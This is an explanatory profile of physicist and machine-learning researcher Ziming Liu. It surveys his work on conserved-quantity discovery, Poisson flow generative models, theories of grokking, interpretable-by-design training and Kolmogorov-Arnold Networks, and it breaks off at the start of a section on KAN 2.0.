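# Ziming Liu on grokking, Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks and interpretable-by-design models

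## Ziming Liu's path from physics to neural networks

Ziming Liu is a physicist and machine-learning researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He studies neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence (AI), and focuses on the difficulty of telling how a trained network reaches its answers. He builds very small networks and looks for simple laws in their behavior, as a physicist does with nature, and he also designs networks whose workings people can read directly. His best-known papers introduce Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks (KANs), which learn a curve on each connection instead of the single number an ordinary network learns, and offer explanations of grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but gets new examples right only much later.

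Liu studied physics as an undergraduate at Peking University, where he applied statistical and machine-learning tools to data from colliding atomic nuclei. His 2024 CV then lists five months at Microsoft Research Asia and, from February 2021, a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) under the physicist Max Tegmark. His thesis is dated September 2025. Tsinghua University now lists him as an assistant professor but gives no starting date. He may have held a position at Stanford in between. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026), which he wrote with his regular co-author Yizhou Liu and others, gives his affiliations as MIT and Stanford. This is weak evidence, and his Tsinghua profile does not list Stanford.

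In *AI + Science*, an AIVO interview from shortly after his doctorate, Liu said that he and Tegmark began by applying AI to physics. They later turned to AI itself, because they felt more remained to be done there, and kept physics as a tool. Liu's thesis, *Enlightening Artificial Intelligence with Science*, divides the work into three strands. Science for AI uses ideas from mathematics, physics and neuroscience to build more transparent models. Science of AI explains the puzzling behaviour of existing models, mostly by studying simplified versions of them. AI for science uses networks to find laws and structures in scientific data. The page of Tsinghua University's *Liu Ziming AI Science Research Group* still sorts his publications under these headings.

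### A small network

AI for science came first, and one of the networks Liu trained for it is small enough to illustrate the basic terms. The network is part of *AI Poincaré* (Liu and Tegmark, 2020), a program that looks for conserved quantities, such as energy, that stay constant while a system moves. The simplest system they tried was a harmonic oscillator, in effect a mass bouncing on a spring. Two numbers describe its state at any moment, the position x and the velocity v. Liu and Tegmark took states from the oscillator's recorded path, added random noise to move each one slightly off the path, and trained the network to undo the shift.

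The network is a standard multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The two input numbers go to a first layer of 256 units. Each unit multiplies each input by a separate number, called a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. A layer therefore computes σ(Wx + b), where x is here the whole list of inputs, W the table of weights, b the constants and σ the fixed function. The 256 results feed a second layer of 256 units, and those feed two outputs, the network's estimate of the original state. Without σ, extra layers would add nothing, because the whole network would reduce to a single weighted sum for each output. The oscillator network has about 67,000 adjustable weights and constants.

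Training means adjusting those numbers to reduce the loss, a measure of error. Here the loss is the average squared distance between the network's answer and the true state, and an optimizer changed all the weights a little at a time over 5,000 steps. A network with enough weights can reach a low loss on the training examples by memorizing them, so Liu and Tegmark trained on the odd-numbered points of each path and held back the even-numbered ones. The error on the first set is the training loss, and the error on the second is the test loss. Generalization is correct performance on examples outside the training data, and a low test loss is the usual evidence for it. For a planet's orbit at a medium noise level, the training loss was 0.00074 and the test loss 0.00083, so this network generalized, though the test was easy because each held-back point sits between two training points on the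 same path.

The weight norm is the overall size of the network's weights, calculated as the square root of the sum of their squares. Weight decay is an optional training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if shrinking it would raise the loss. Both are important in Liu's theories of grokking. A representation is the list of numbers a network uses to encode an input internally. In this network, the 256 values that the second layer produces for a state are one representation of that state.

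Anyone can print out the 67,000 numbers and follow every multiplication, but they still wouldn't learn that the oscillator's states lie on a circle, or that this has anything to do with energy. This is what researchers mean when they call such a network a black box.

### From a path to a formula

What Liu and Tegmark wanted from the network was something a physicist could use. Their method rests on a fact about geometry. Suppose the mass and the stiffness of the spring both equal 1. The oscillator then moves as x = cos t and v = −sin t, or some larger or smaller version of the same motion. Plot position against velocity and the path is a circle. The plane has two dimensions and the circle has one, so something must confine the motion, and each independent conserved quantity removes one dimension. In general

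number of conserved quantities = dimensions of the state space − dimensions of the path,

which for the oscillator gives 2 − 1 = 1. The one quantity is the energy, H = ½(x² + v²). The check takes a line: H changes at the rate x·v + v·(acceleration), the spring makes the acceleration equal to −x, and the two terms cancel.

AI Poincaré starts without any of this. It has only a list of points, and it uses the knocking and undoing to measure the dimension of the path. The network can at best move a displaced point to the nearest place on the path, which removes the part of the displacement that points away from the circle and leaves the part that runs along it. Repeating this thousands of times from one starting point produces a thin streak of corrected points. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then measures how much of the spread lies in each direction. Liu and Tegmark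 counted one conserved quantity for each direction whose share was less than a tenth of what an even split would give, or below 5% in two dimensions.

If the knocks are tiny, leftover noise spreads the points evenly in all directions. If they are as large as the circle, the points cover all of it and look two-dimensional. Liu and Tegmark scanned a range of sizes and found a clear dip in the apparent dimension at around a tenth of the path's overall spread.

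The method found the right number of conserved quantities for all five systems they tried, including six for three bodies moving under gravity in a plane. They then passed the data to AI Feynman, an earlier program from Tegmark's group that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. AI Feynman recovered formulas for 10 of the 13 conservation laws, including the oscillator's energy but not the energy of the three-body system. The experiment tested rediscovery, since all of these answers were already in textbooks.

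The count also depends on the recorded path, which can be simpler than the laws behind it. A double pendulum released at about 65 degrees settles into a repeating loop, and the method reports three conserved quantities (4 − 1), although in general only the energy stays constant. Liu and Tegmark reasonably present this as the discovery of a periodic orbit, but with an unknown system, a user would still have to work out whether the extra conserved quantities came from the system's laws or from a periodic orbit.

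In all of this work, the network is a tool, and nobody reads what is inside it. Other methods extract the readable results, the count and the formula, from the network's output or from the data. Liu said in the AIVO interview that once a model fits the data, human scientists find it very hard to extract what it has learned, while a physics textbook is full of compact equations like E = mc². By his account, KANs grew out of this problem, as an attempt to build the symbolic structure into the network itself. He thus thinks of a readable result as a physicist would, as a short formula that a person can check by hand. That standard is demanding, and it suits problems where a short formula exists.

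### Symmetries, new equations and precision

Several papers extended the approach. *AI Poincaré 2.0* (2022) finds conservation laws from a system's differential equations instead of its recorded paths. Liu writes on an older version of his homepage that a 2023 successor, the Sparse Invariant Detector, found 14 conserved quantities in a fluid mechanics problem where specialists had known of 12, and 3 in an atmospheric chemistry problem where they had known of 2.

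In *Machine-learning hidden symmetries*, Liu and Tegmark (2021) looked for symmetries that appear only in the right coordinates. They trained a network to transform the coordinates, using a loss that measured how much the transformed equations violated the symmetry. The network recovered the Gullstrand-Painlevé form of Schwarzschild's description of a non-rotating black hole, in which space at a given moment looks the same from place to place. Physicists had taken 17 years to find this simplification.

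Physics-Augmented Learning (2021), by Liu, Yunyue Chen, Yuanqi Du and Tegmark, presents a framework for putting physical knowledge into a model. It combines physics-informed learning, an established method in which known laws constrain the training, with a new method called physics-augmented learning.

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *OptPDE*, adjusted the 33 coefficients of a general equation to give it as many conserved quantities as possible, reversing the usual problem of finding the conserved quantities of a given equation. They obtained four families of equations from 5,000 random starts, one already known and three new as far as they could tell. People chose the building blocks beforehand and checked and interpreted the results afterwards.

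Errors too small to matter in image recognition can make a search for exact formulas fail. In *Precision Machine Learning*, Michaud, Liu and Tegmark (2022) asked how small a network's error can get. Using a better optimizer and a second network trained on the first one's remaining error, they reached about 10⁻¹⁴ on simple one-variable problems, close to the 10⁻¹⁶ rounding limit of ordinary computer arithmetic. On a six-variable problem, the same methods only reduced the error from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴.

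### Images as electric charges

Poisson Flow Generative Models goes in the opposite direction, applying physics to AI. A generative model produces new samples, such as images, that resemble its training data. Diffusion models, a leading kind, use a process from physics to spread the data out into noise, and train a network to reverse it. Liu told AIVO that he and his colleagues questioned what set diffusion apart and concluded that it was not that special.

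*Poisson Flow Generative Models* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses electrostatics instead. An image with N pixel values is a point in N-dimensional space. The method adds a dimension, z, and treats each training image as a positive charge on the flat surface z = 0. A positively charged particle released just above the surface is repelled by these charges and drifts outward along a field line until it crosses a very large hemisphere. As the hemisphere grows, the crossing points of many such particles approach an even spread, however unevenly the charges are arranged.

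The proof uses Gauss's law, which ties the amount of field leaving a region to the charge inside it. A patch of the surface that holds twice as much data sends out twice as much field, and the same amount must reach the hemisphere. From very far away, the whole dataset looks like a single point charge, whose field is equally strong in every direction, so twice the field covers twice the area of the hemisphere. To make a new image, one picks a random point on the hemisphere and follows its field line backwards to z = 0. Xu and colleagues show why the extra dimension is essential. If charge is spread evenly over a flat disk and no dimension is added, every backward path ends at the disk's centre, so the model would produce the same sample each time.

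The network learns the direction of the field at each point. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, the method had the best scores of its class in 2022. It roughly matched the leading diffusion-type samplers, which add fresh randomness at every step, and ran 10 to 20 times faster. Researchers still build on the idea. *Overclocking Electrostatic Generative Models* (2025) extends PFGM++, a 2023 successor that adds several dimensions instead of one, and *FORCE-Interior* (2026) adapts Poisson flow to the reconstruction of CT scans. *Unlocking the Duality between Flow and Field Matching* (2026) identifies Poisson flow as the only known framework that can be described both as a field and as a flow of probability.

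Liu's thesis lists Poisson flow among its examples of "building white boxes with science". That description fits the method better than the trained model. Electrostatics determines what the network has to compute, and a theorem guarantees that an exact field would reproduce the data. But the network that approximates the field is an ordinary image network, and its weights are no easier to interpret than those of the oscillator network.

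## Why networks generalize late: Liu's theories of grokking

Alethea Power and colleagues first reported grokking in small transformers, the type of network behind language models, trained on tables of arithmetic. The usual test problem is modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after division, as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 gives 1. A network can fit its training examples thousands of steps before it gets the rest of the table right, and the improvement then comes quite suddenly. The puzzle is what changes in the meantime, since the training loss is already close to zero. Liu first explained the delay by how a network represents numbers, and then by the size of its weights. Later researchers have mostly argued about how the two explanations fit together.

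### Numbers that line up

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, reduced the problem to ordinary addition in a very simple network. Each number i has a trainable vector Eᵢ that starts out random. To answer 6 + 8, the network adds E₆ and E₈ and passes the sum to a decoder, a small MLP trained to output the label for 14.

Suppose 6 + 8 is in the training set and 5 + 9 is not. If training has moved the vectors so that E₅ + E₉ = E₆ + E₈, the four vectors form a parallelogram. The decoder then receives the same input for both problems, so once it has learned to answer 14 for 6 + 8, it also answers 14 for 5 + 9. If the vectors are still random, E₅ + E₉ lies somewhere else, and the decoder's answer to 5 + 9 is no better than a guess. The decoder can fit the training examples in either case.

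The pressure towards parallelograms comes from training examples that share an answer. If the decoder gives different outputs for different inputs, two sums with the same label must coincide. Real decoders don't have to obey this condition, so it is an idealization. Liu and colleagues used it to write an effective loss that leaves the decoder out altogether:

ℓ = (average of |Eᵢ + Eⱼ − Eₘ − Eₙ|²) ÷ (sum of |Eₖ|²),

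where the average runs over pairs of training examples with i + j = m + n. If 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 are both in the training set, the loss pulls E₁ to the midpoint of E₀ and E₂. If 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 are there too, it pulls E₂ to the midpoint of E₁ and E₃. With enough such constraints, all the numbers end up evenly spaced on a line, and then every parallelogram closes, including those for unseen problems.

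For the numbers 0 to 9, "enough" in the theory is about 40% of the possible examples, or 22 out of 55. A rough count shows why. The ten positions on a line are ten unknowns, but shifting or stretching the whole line changes nothing, so two of them stay free and the data must supply eight equations. Twenty-two random examples cover, on average, between 13 and 14 of the 19 possible totals. Each additional example with a total already covered adds one equation, so the 22 examples supply about eight. Trained networks also began to arrange the numbers on a line at around 40%.

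The theory also estimates how long grokking takes. Under the effective loss, each component of the disorder in the vectors decays as e^(−λt), with its own rate λ. The rates for the shift and the stretch are always zero. The next smallest rate, λ₃, belongs to the slowest component that has to disappear, so the grokking time is about 1/λ₃, or 1/(λ₃η) training steps at learning rate η. Below the data threshold, λ₃ is usually zero, so the theory predicts no grokking. Above it, λ₃ grows with the amount of data, which fits Power's observation that more data brings earlier grokking. For real networks, the theory gets this trend right but the step counts wrong, perhaps because it has no decoder.

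The decoder is also what makes memorization possible, so Liu and colleagues studied it separately. They trained grids of networks with different learning rates and different weight decay on the decoder, and recorded when accuracy passed 90%, allowing 100,000 steps. They named four phases:

| Phase | Training accuracy passes 90% | Accuracy on new examples passes 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | yes | yes, less than 1,000 steps later |
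| Grokking | yes | yes, but at least 1,000 steps later |
| Memorization | yes | no |
| Confusion | no | no |

If the decoder learns much faster than the vectors, it memorizes the examples before any structure forms. Grokking lies between comprehension and memorization on these diagrams, so the paper treats it as a symptom of badly chosen settings. In a transformer trained on addition modulo 53, strong dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, removed the delay and brought generalization to under 1,000 steps. The transformer's vectors formed a circle instead of a line, as expected when the numbers wrap around, and the circle appeared just as the network generalized. GenEFT, a 2024 framework by David Baek, Liu and Tegmark, extends the effective theory from addition to learning the relations in a graph.

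### The weight norm

The effective theory applies only when we know what a good representation looks like, and we don't for photographs or film reviews. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) looked for an explanation that doesn't need this knowledge. They fixed a network's weight norm, found the lowest training loss possible at that norm, recorded the network's test loss, and repeated this for many norms. The training loss plotted against the norm is L-shaped. It drops and then stays near zero, because large weights offer many ways to fit the data. The test loss is U-shaped, with its lowest point near a critical norm w_c.

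A network that starts with large weights quickly reaches a nearby solution that fits the training data. At that point the training loss is flat and gives it no further direction. Weight decay of strength γ still shrinks the weights, as w(t) = w₀e^(−γt), and the network generalizes when the norm reaches w_c. Solving for the time gives

t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c)/γ.

If the weights start at twice the critical norm, the logarithm is 0.69. Each training step advances t by the learning rate, so at a learning rate of 0.0003 the wait is about 77,000 steps when γ = 0.03 and about 2,300 when γ = 1. These settings come from a toy experiment in the paper, in which one network learned to imitate another. The imitating network generalized late with weak decay, sooner with strong decay, and did not generalize without decay.

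Standard starting weights are usually no larger than w_c, which would explain why people rarely see grokking outside arithmetic. It also suggests that larger starting weights could cause grokking in other tasks. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarged the starting weights. The network fitted its training images quickly and improved on new ones much later. With 1,000 film reviews from IMDb and starting weights six times the normal size, a network fitted the data within about 100 steps and began to generalize at around 1,000, though the jump was less sharp. On QM9, a database of small molecules, test loss fell suddenly at around 10,000 steps when the starting weights were tripled.

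The QM9 network had no weight decay, so the formula predicts an infinite delay, yet the network eventually improved. The paper attributes this late improvement to implicit regularization, a tendency of training itself to favour simpler solutions. That may well be right, but the formula doesn't include it.

Arithmetic networks grok even from ordinary starting weights, which *Omnigrok* attributes to how they represent numbers. The decoder has to sort on the order of p² unrelated points when the p numbers are in random positions, but only about p when they are in line. Memorizing the disordered version takes larger weights, so the weight norm rises while the network overfits and later falls below its starting value. Liu and colleagues nearly eliminated grokking on the kind of task where Power found it by holding a transformer's norm at 0.8 times its usual starting value throughout training on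 addition modulo 113. Training and test accuracy then rose almost together.

### Must the norm fall?

Some networks grok while their weight norm keeps rising, which should not happen if generalizing solutions cluster around one norm. Golechha reported in 2024 that networks grokked on MNIST and IMDb outside the expected range of norms, even with no weight decay and a rising norm. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, also found grokking with no weight decay and a rising norm, in modular arithmetic. However, their networks learned by distillation, copying the output probabilities of another network that had already grokked a similar task. Those outputs carry information about a solution that generalizes, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary training. When Singh and colleagues trained networks without distillation or weight decay, they saw no grokking within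 15,000 steps.

A direct test has to control the norm. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, first let MLPs train freely on modular addition and found that they generalized at almost the same norm each time, within 1 or 2% across different amounts of data. That looks like a threshold. They then rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of this value, and the networks generalized at whatever norm they were held at. What changed was the wait:

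| Norm held, relative to the free-training value | Median steps to generalize |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

Up to about 1.25, the delay grows exponentially, roughly tripling with each 15% increase. None of the networks held at 1.30 generalized before step 20,000, so a shorter experiment would have made it look as if a high norm prevents grokking. The result supports *Omnigrok* on timing but is evidence against the idea that a network must reach a particular norm. But rescaling the weights once, without holding the norm fixed afterward, had little effect. Holding it fixed also gave little control over the delay in transformers with layer normalization, a standard component that rescales a network's internal signals and so makes the size of most weights irrelevant.

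Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, manipulated the representation instead, adding a second training loss that pulled together the internal representations of chosen groups of examples in modular addition. When the examples in each group shared the correct answer, a + b, 22 of 30 networks generalized within 50,000 passes through the data. When they shared a − b, 14 of 15 did, though typically no faster than usual. With random groups, none of 20 did. Howe argues that a − b requires the same periodic features as a + b, while a network can fit random groups only by memorizing them.

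The extra loss also raised the weight norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150. To check whether the norm was responsible for the effect, Howe imposed the same sequence of norms on networks without the extra loss, and 0 of 15 generalized. This result alone is consistent with the norm account, which predicts a very long wait at two or three times the usual norm. The comparison with the networks that had the correct groups is more informative, because most of them generalized at those same norms. Howe describes the finding as a boundary on Truong's law, not a contradiction of it. His fastest networks had the correct groups and a norm held down at 45. All ten generalized, at a median of 8.6 times the normal speed. These results suggest that the representation, more than the norm, determines whether a network generalizes, while the norm strongly influences when. Howe tested only one task and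 one small architecture.

Another line of work explains why the representation keeps changing after the network has fitted its data. In 2023 Tanishq Kumar and colleagues linked grokking to a move from "lazy" training, in which a network's features barely change, to "rich" training, in which it learns new ones. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, explain this shift in a simplified class of networks. Weight decay stops the network from fitting its targets exactly, and the leftover error is proportionally largest where the current features describe the task worst. That error keeps reshaping the features long after every training answer is correct. The theory predicts a delay inversely proportional to the learning rate times the weight decay, which matched results from a large grid of trained networks.

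*Omnigrok* predicts the same dependence from a shrinking norm, and the prediction held over roughly two orders of magnitude in modular addition. But Pracher and colleagues point out that even linear models, which learn no features, can show this dependence. The successful prediction is therefore weaker evidence for *Omnigrok*'s mechanism than it first appears.

Liu had his own doubts about the norm by 2023. In *Grokking as Compression*, Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023) proposed the linear mapping number, which estimates how many separate linear functions a network is using. For each pair of inputs, they moved in a straight line from one to the other and measured how straight the output's path was, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the output's path is straight, the two inputs count as sharing one linear function. If the data fall into c equal groups that each share a function, the linear mapping number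 is c. An entropy formula handles less tidy cases.

Their simplest argument for the linear mapping number is that it is always 1 for a deep network with no nonlinear functions, while the network's weight norm can be anything. Between memorization and generalization on three algorithmic tasks, the linear mapping number fell steadily and had a nearly linear relation to test loss, while the norm's relation to test loss was more complicated. In a task on five pairs of binary digits, the linear mapping number turned at 15 and at 20. They interpret these values as three cases per digit if the network treats (0,1) and (1,0) alike, and four if it doesn't. The linear mapping number describes the compression, but they didn't intervene on it as Truong did on the norm, so the results only suggest that compression causes generalization.

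### Which algorithm does the network learn?

A network that arranges numbers in a circle can add them in more than one way. Neel Nanda and colleagues had analyzed a transformer that did modular addition and found that it used a procedure much like reading a clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a slightly different network used a different procedure.

Both procedures begin by placing each number on a circle. On a 12-hour dial, 10 sits at 300° and 3 at 90°. The Clock algorithm adds the angles to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. A network represents each angle by its coordinates, the cosine and sine, so it adds angles using the identity cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, which requires multiplying the two inputs together. Attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each input position contributes to another, can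 perform this multiplication.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre at 15°. The midpoints of 0 and 1, of 4 and 9, and of every other pair that adds up to 1 lie on the same line. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to find which pair of opposite slices contains the midpoint. It then doubles the angle of the line to get the answer's position on the dial. The approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t makes this doubling possible using only absolute values and subtraction, which ordinary layers compute easily.

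The method fails when two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, though the answers are 8 and 10. The midpoint gets closer to the centre as the inputs move apart, so a Pizza network's outputs should be less confident for distant pairs. This gave Zhong and colleagues a way to tell the algorithms apart. They trained one network with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed at a constant, both on addition modulo 59. In the constant-attention network, they isolated single circles and compared the outputs with each formula. The Clock formula explained about 75% of the variance and the Pizza formula about 99%. The Clock formula still fits fairly well because the two differ only by a factor that depends on the distance between the inputs.

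As they gradually increased attention between these extremes, networks switched fairly abruptly from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at higher levels of attention. These results cover only networks with clearly circular representations, about a third of the one-layer transformers they trained. The others used lines or more complicated curves that the paper mostly doesn't explain.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, dispute that the networks learned two different algorithms. Across hundreds of networks, they grouped the first-layer neurons that respond to the same circle and examined each group as a whole. Networks with learned attention and networks with constant attention both produced a filled disc, the shape that comes from adding two points on a circle. Even the original Clock network, which they downloaded,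 produced this shape. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues have strong evidence for a shared first-layer representation, but it is less clear whether the whole computation is the same. One of Zhong's tests measures whether an output responds equally to small changes in either input, as the Pizza algorithm requires. They reran it on every combination of inputs and outputs, and report in their appendix a very strong difference between the two kinds of network, although the ranges overlap. They also found a few neurons in the learned-attention networks that respond to products of the inputs. Learned attention probably adds some Clock-like multiplication to a mostly Pizza-like base, in which case both "two algorithms" and "the same algorithm" are overstatements.

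Networks also differ in which circles they use. A circle can step through the numbers in ones, in twos, in seventeens and so on, which gives 29 circles for addition modulo 59. A network's random starting vectors contain a faint trace of every circle, but only three to five remain after training. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, a study that Liu co-supervised, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested whether the starting vectors determine which circles survive. Over many runs, the correlation between a circle's initial strength and its survival rate was 0.85. When the researchers made one circle much stronger than the rest at the start, it survived nearly every time, so the relation is at least partly causal. Initial strength only affects the odds, since strong circles sometimes died out and circles that started near zero occasionally recovered.

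One surviving circle was not enough to do the task, and the loss came close to zero only with three. Ding and colleagues also found that more circles survived when the vectors were longer. They suggest that this redundancy may make a network more robust but harder to interpret.

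## Networks built or trained to be readable

Zhong and Ding analyzed their networks after training and needed statistical tools to find the circles inside them. Mechanistic interpretability research usually starts with a trained network and tries to recover its algorithm from its weights and internal activity. Liu has also tried to make networks interpretable by design, choosing a training method or an architecture that makes their structure easy to see.

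### Charging for wire

The units in a layer of an ordinary MLP have no positions. If someone shuffles them and moves their connections along with them, the network computes exactly the same thing, so training has no reason to bring related units together. In a brain, long connections cost energy and space. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, copied this cost. Their brain-inspired modular training gives every unit a position in a plane, with one layer above another, and minimizes

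loss = prediction error + λ × (sum of length × |weight| over all connections),

plus a small charge for the constants. The number λ sets how much the wiring counts. In the experiments with formulas, a connection straight up to the next layer cost 0.1 per unit of weight, and one across the full width of the network cost more than ten times as much.

Small changes to the weights can leave two strongly connected units stuck at opposite ends of their layers. So every 200 steps, the method tries swapping the most important units with others in the same layer, and keeps any swap that shortens the wiring. Each unit keeps its connections when it moves, so swapping doesn't change the network's outputs.

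A network trained on two formulas with no inputs in common split into two separate halves. In a network trained on √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²), one layer shrank to a single active unit, whose value closely followed the expression under the root. A network trained on addition modulo 59 formed three branches, and removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Each branch probably supplies evidence that the others lack, which fits Ding's later finding that a network needs about three circles. Liu and colleagues compare the branches to voters, but a simple majority vote would survive the loss of one of three voters.

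For the 24 ways of reordering four objects, the network kept nine active units in its input representation. 3 × 3 matrices, which also have nine entries, can represent these reorderings. The units match the matrix entries only loosely, because the best linear conversion from the matrices to the units left 56% of the units' squared size unexplained.

The loss in accuracy depended on the task. Accuracy stayed at 100% on three classification tasks and fell from 98.5% to 98.0% on the MNIST digits. Errors on the three sets of formulas remained small but rose by factors of about 1.3, 8 and 11. The wiring was also sensitive to the initial weights. For modular addition, adding noise of one part in a million to them produced a visibly different network. Liu and colleagues expected interpretable networks to make AI safer and more controllable, but they had tried the method only on toy problems and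 did not know whether it would work on larger ones.

In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona, the neuroscientist Ila Fiete and colleagues (2023) applied the method to recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back in at each step. These networks often develop groups of units that serve the same subtask, but the units in a group are scattered rather than close together as in a brain. The researchers placed 400 units on a square grid and trained them on 20 tasks modelled on experiments with rodents and monkeys. About 100 units remained important, and those with similar functions ended up next to each other. To test whether this was chance, they shuffled the positions 10,000 times and found that the trained network was far more clustered than the shuffled ones. Networks trained with an ordinary penalty on weights, or with none, were no more clustered than chance. The wiring penalty also gave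 a better trade-off between error and sparsity than the ordinary penalty on the 20 tasks, but the two were about equal on a harder set of 84 tasks.

Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, replaced the standard classification loss with one based on the distance between a representation and a learned centre for each answer, so that training can converge to a finite point. They report that models trained this way have more readable representations, need less data and show less grokking. *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (2026), however, describes the research on this loss so far as limited in scope. Liao, Liu and Tegmark (2023), in *Generating Interpretable Networks using Hypernetworks*, trained one network to write the weights of another while controlling the second network's complexity. For summing absolute values,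 this method produced three different algorithms, only one of which they had expected.

### From a theorem to a network

KANs change the architecture itself. They are named after a theorem that the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold established in the 1950s. It states that one-variable functions and addition are enough to build any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region:

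f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p φ_{q,p}(x_p) ),

where p runs from 1 to n and q from 1 to 2n + 1. For two inputs, that means ten inner functions φ and five outer functions Φ.

Machine-learning researchers had mostly dismissed the theorem because its inner functions can be extremely jagged, even fractal, which makes them very hard for a network to learn. In *KAN*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued that most functions in science are smooth and built up from simple steps, and that a network need not keep the theorem's two-step form. They noticed that both steps apply a separate one-variable function to each input and add up the results, and they called this operation a KAN layer. A KAN can stack any number of these layers, with a learnable function on every connection and nodes that only add. Its shape is written as a list of node counts, so the theorem's formula for n inputs corresponds to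 [n, 2n + 1, 1].

Adding layers can make the learned functions smoother. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in the conference version of *KAN*, fitted a four-variable formula made of squares, sines and an exponential. A three-layer network learned smooth curves, while a two-layer network learned wildly oscillating ones and began to overfit. But Liu and colleagues know of no version of the Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem for deeper networks, so those networks lack the theorem's guarantee. KANs were not the first networks based on the theorem, as *A preliminary study on continual learning in computer vision using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) points out, and others had already used splines as learnable functions.

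A spline is a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces. Each connection in a KAN computes

φ(x) = w_b · x/(1 + e⁻ˣ) + w_s · Σᵢ cᵢBᵢ(x).

The Bᵢ are fixed bumps, each covering a short stretch of the input range, and training adjusts their heights cᵢ. With five intervals and cubic pieces, each connection has eight heights to learn, compared with one weight per connection in an MLP.

More intervals allow a more accurate curve. Once a KAN has trained on a coarse grid, the program fits a finer spline to each coarse one and continues training, without having to retrain a larger network from scratch. Liu and colleagues prove that if the target has a smooth KAN form, cubic splines can reach an error proportional to G⁻⁴, where G is the number of intervals, however many inputs there are. Doubling G should then divide the error by 16, but in a small test it divided the error by about 8.

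Refinement stops helping when the coefficients outnumber the data. A [2,5,1] network has 15 connections, so 1,000 training examples should support about 1,000/15 ≈ 67 intervals, and the test error was lowest at around 50. In the conference version, Liu and colleagues caution that the smoothness assumption is strong and that the scaling will not hold for every application.

### Hooke's law in three curves

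Liu gives the simplest example of a readable KAN in *Philosophical thoughts on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, an essay from 2024. Hooke's law, F = kx, multiplies a spring's stiffness by its extension, but a KAN's nodes can only add. For positive numbers, logarithms solve the problem:

kx = exp(log k + log x).

This [2,1,1] network multiplies k and x using three curves. Two connections take the logarithms of k and x, a node adds them, and the last connection applies the exponential. If k = 2 and x = 3, the node adds 0.693 and 1.099 to get 1.792, and exp(1.792) ≈ 6. Logarithms fail for negative numbers, but kx = ((k + x)² − k² − x²)/2 works for all numbers and needs a [2,2,1] network.

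In practice, nobody knows the right shape in advance. Liu and colleagues demonstrated their procedure on data from exp(sin(πx) + y²), starting with a [2,5,1] network. During training, one penalty shrinks the curves and another concentrates the signal in a few of them. The program then removes every node whose strongest incoming or outgoing curve falls below a threshold, which here left a [2,1,1] network. The user replaces each of the three remaining curves with a known function, stretched and shifted to fit, choosing the function by eye or from the program's suggestions. A last round of training adjusts the constants, and here it produced the correct formula, 1.0e^(1.0y² + 1.0 sin(3.14x)).

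### The original comparisons with MLPs

Liu and colleagues compared KANs with MLPs on 15 special functions from mathematics and physics, such as Bessel functions. On every function, the best KAN had a lower error than the best MLP, by factors of about 1.2 to more than 300. On 27 formulas from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, the two did about equally well. Liu and colleagues suspect that those formulas were too simple to show a difference.

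Liu and his coauthors compared a KAN with an MLP on a differential equation, a Poisson equation with a known solution. The KAN, with about 100 parameters, reached a mean squared error of 10⁻⁷, while the MLP, with about 10,000, reached 10⁻⁵. They acknowledge that the test may have been unfair to the MLP because the solution was a short formula.

The best-known comparison between KANs and MLPs uses knot invariants, quantities that stay the same however a knot is deformed. DeepMind had trained an MLP with about 300,000 parameters to predict one invariant, the signature, from 17 others, with an accuracy of 78.0%. A [17,1,14] KAN with about 200 parameters reached 81.6%. But soon after the preprint appeared, a group at Georgia Tech found that an MLP with only 60 parameters could reach 80%, a result Liu and colleagues report in a later version. Most of the difference in size therefore came from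 DeepMind's use of a network far larger than the problem required.

KANs also typically took ten times as long to train as MLPs with the same number of parameters. Every connection has its own function, so a computer cannot apply one shared function to a large batch of numbers as it does in an MLP. Liu and colleagues called the slowness an engineering problem and advised anyone who needed fast training to use an MLP.

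### KAN 2.0 and other versions

A plain KAN that has learned to multiply is hard to read. It uses two addition nodes and an identity involving squares, which a user has to recognize from the shapes of the curves. *KAN 2.0* (2024, published in Physical Review X in 2025) addresses this by adding nodes that multiply. The new network learned xy with one multiplication node, and its learned curves were straight lines.

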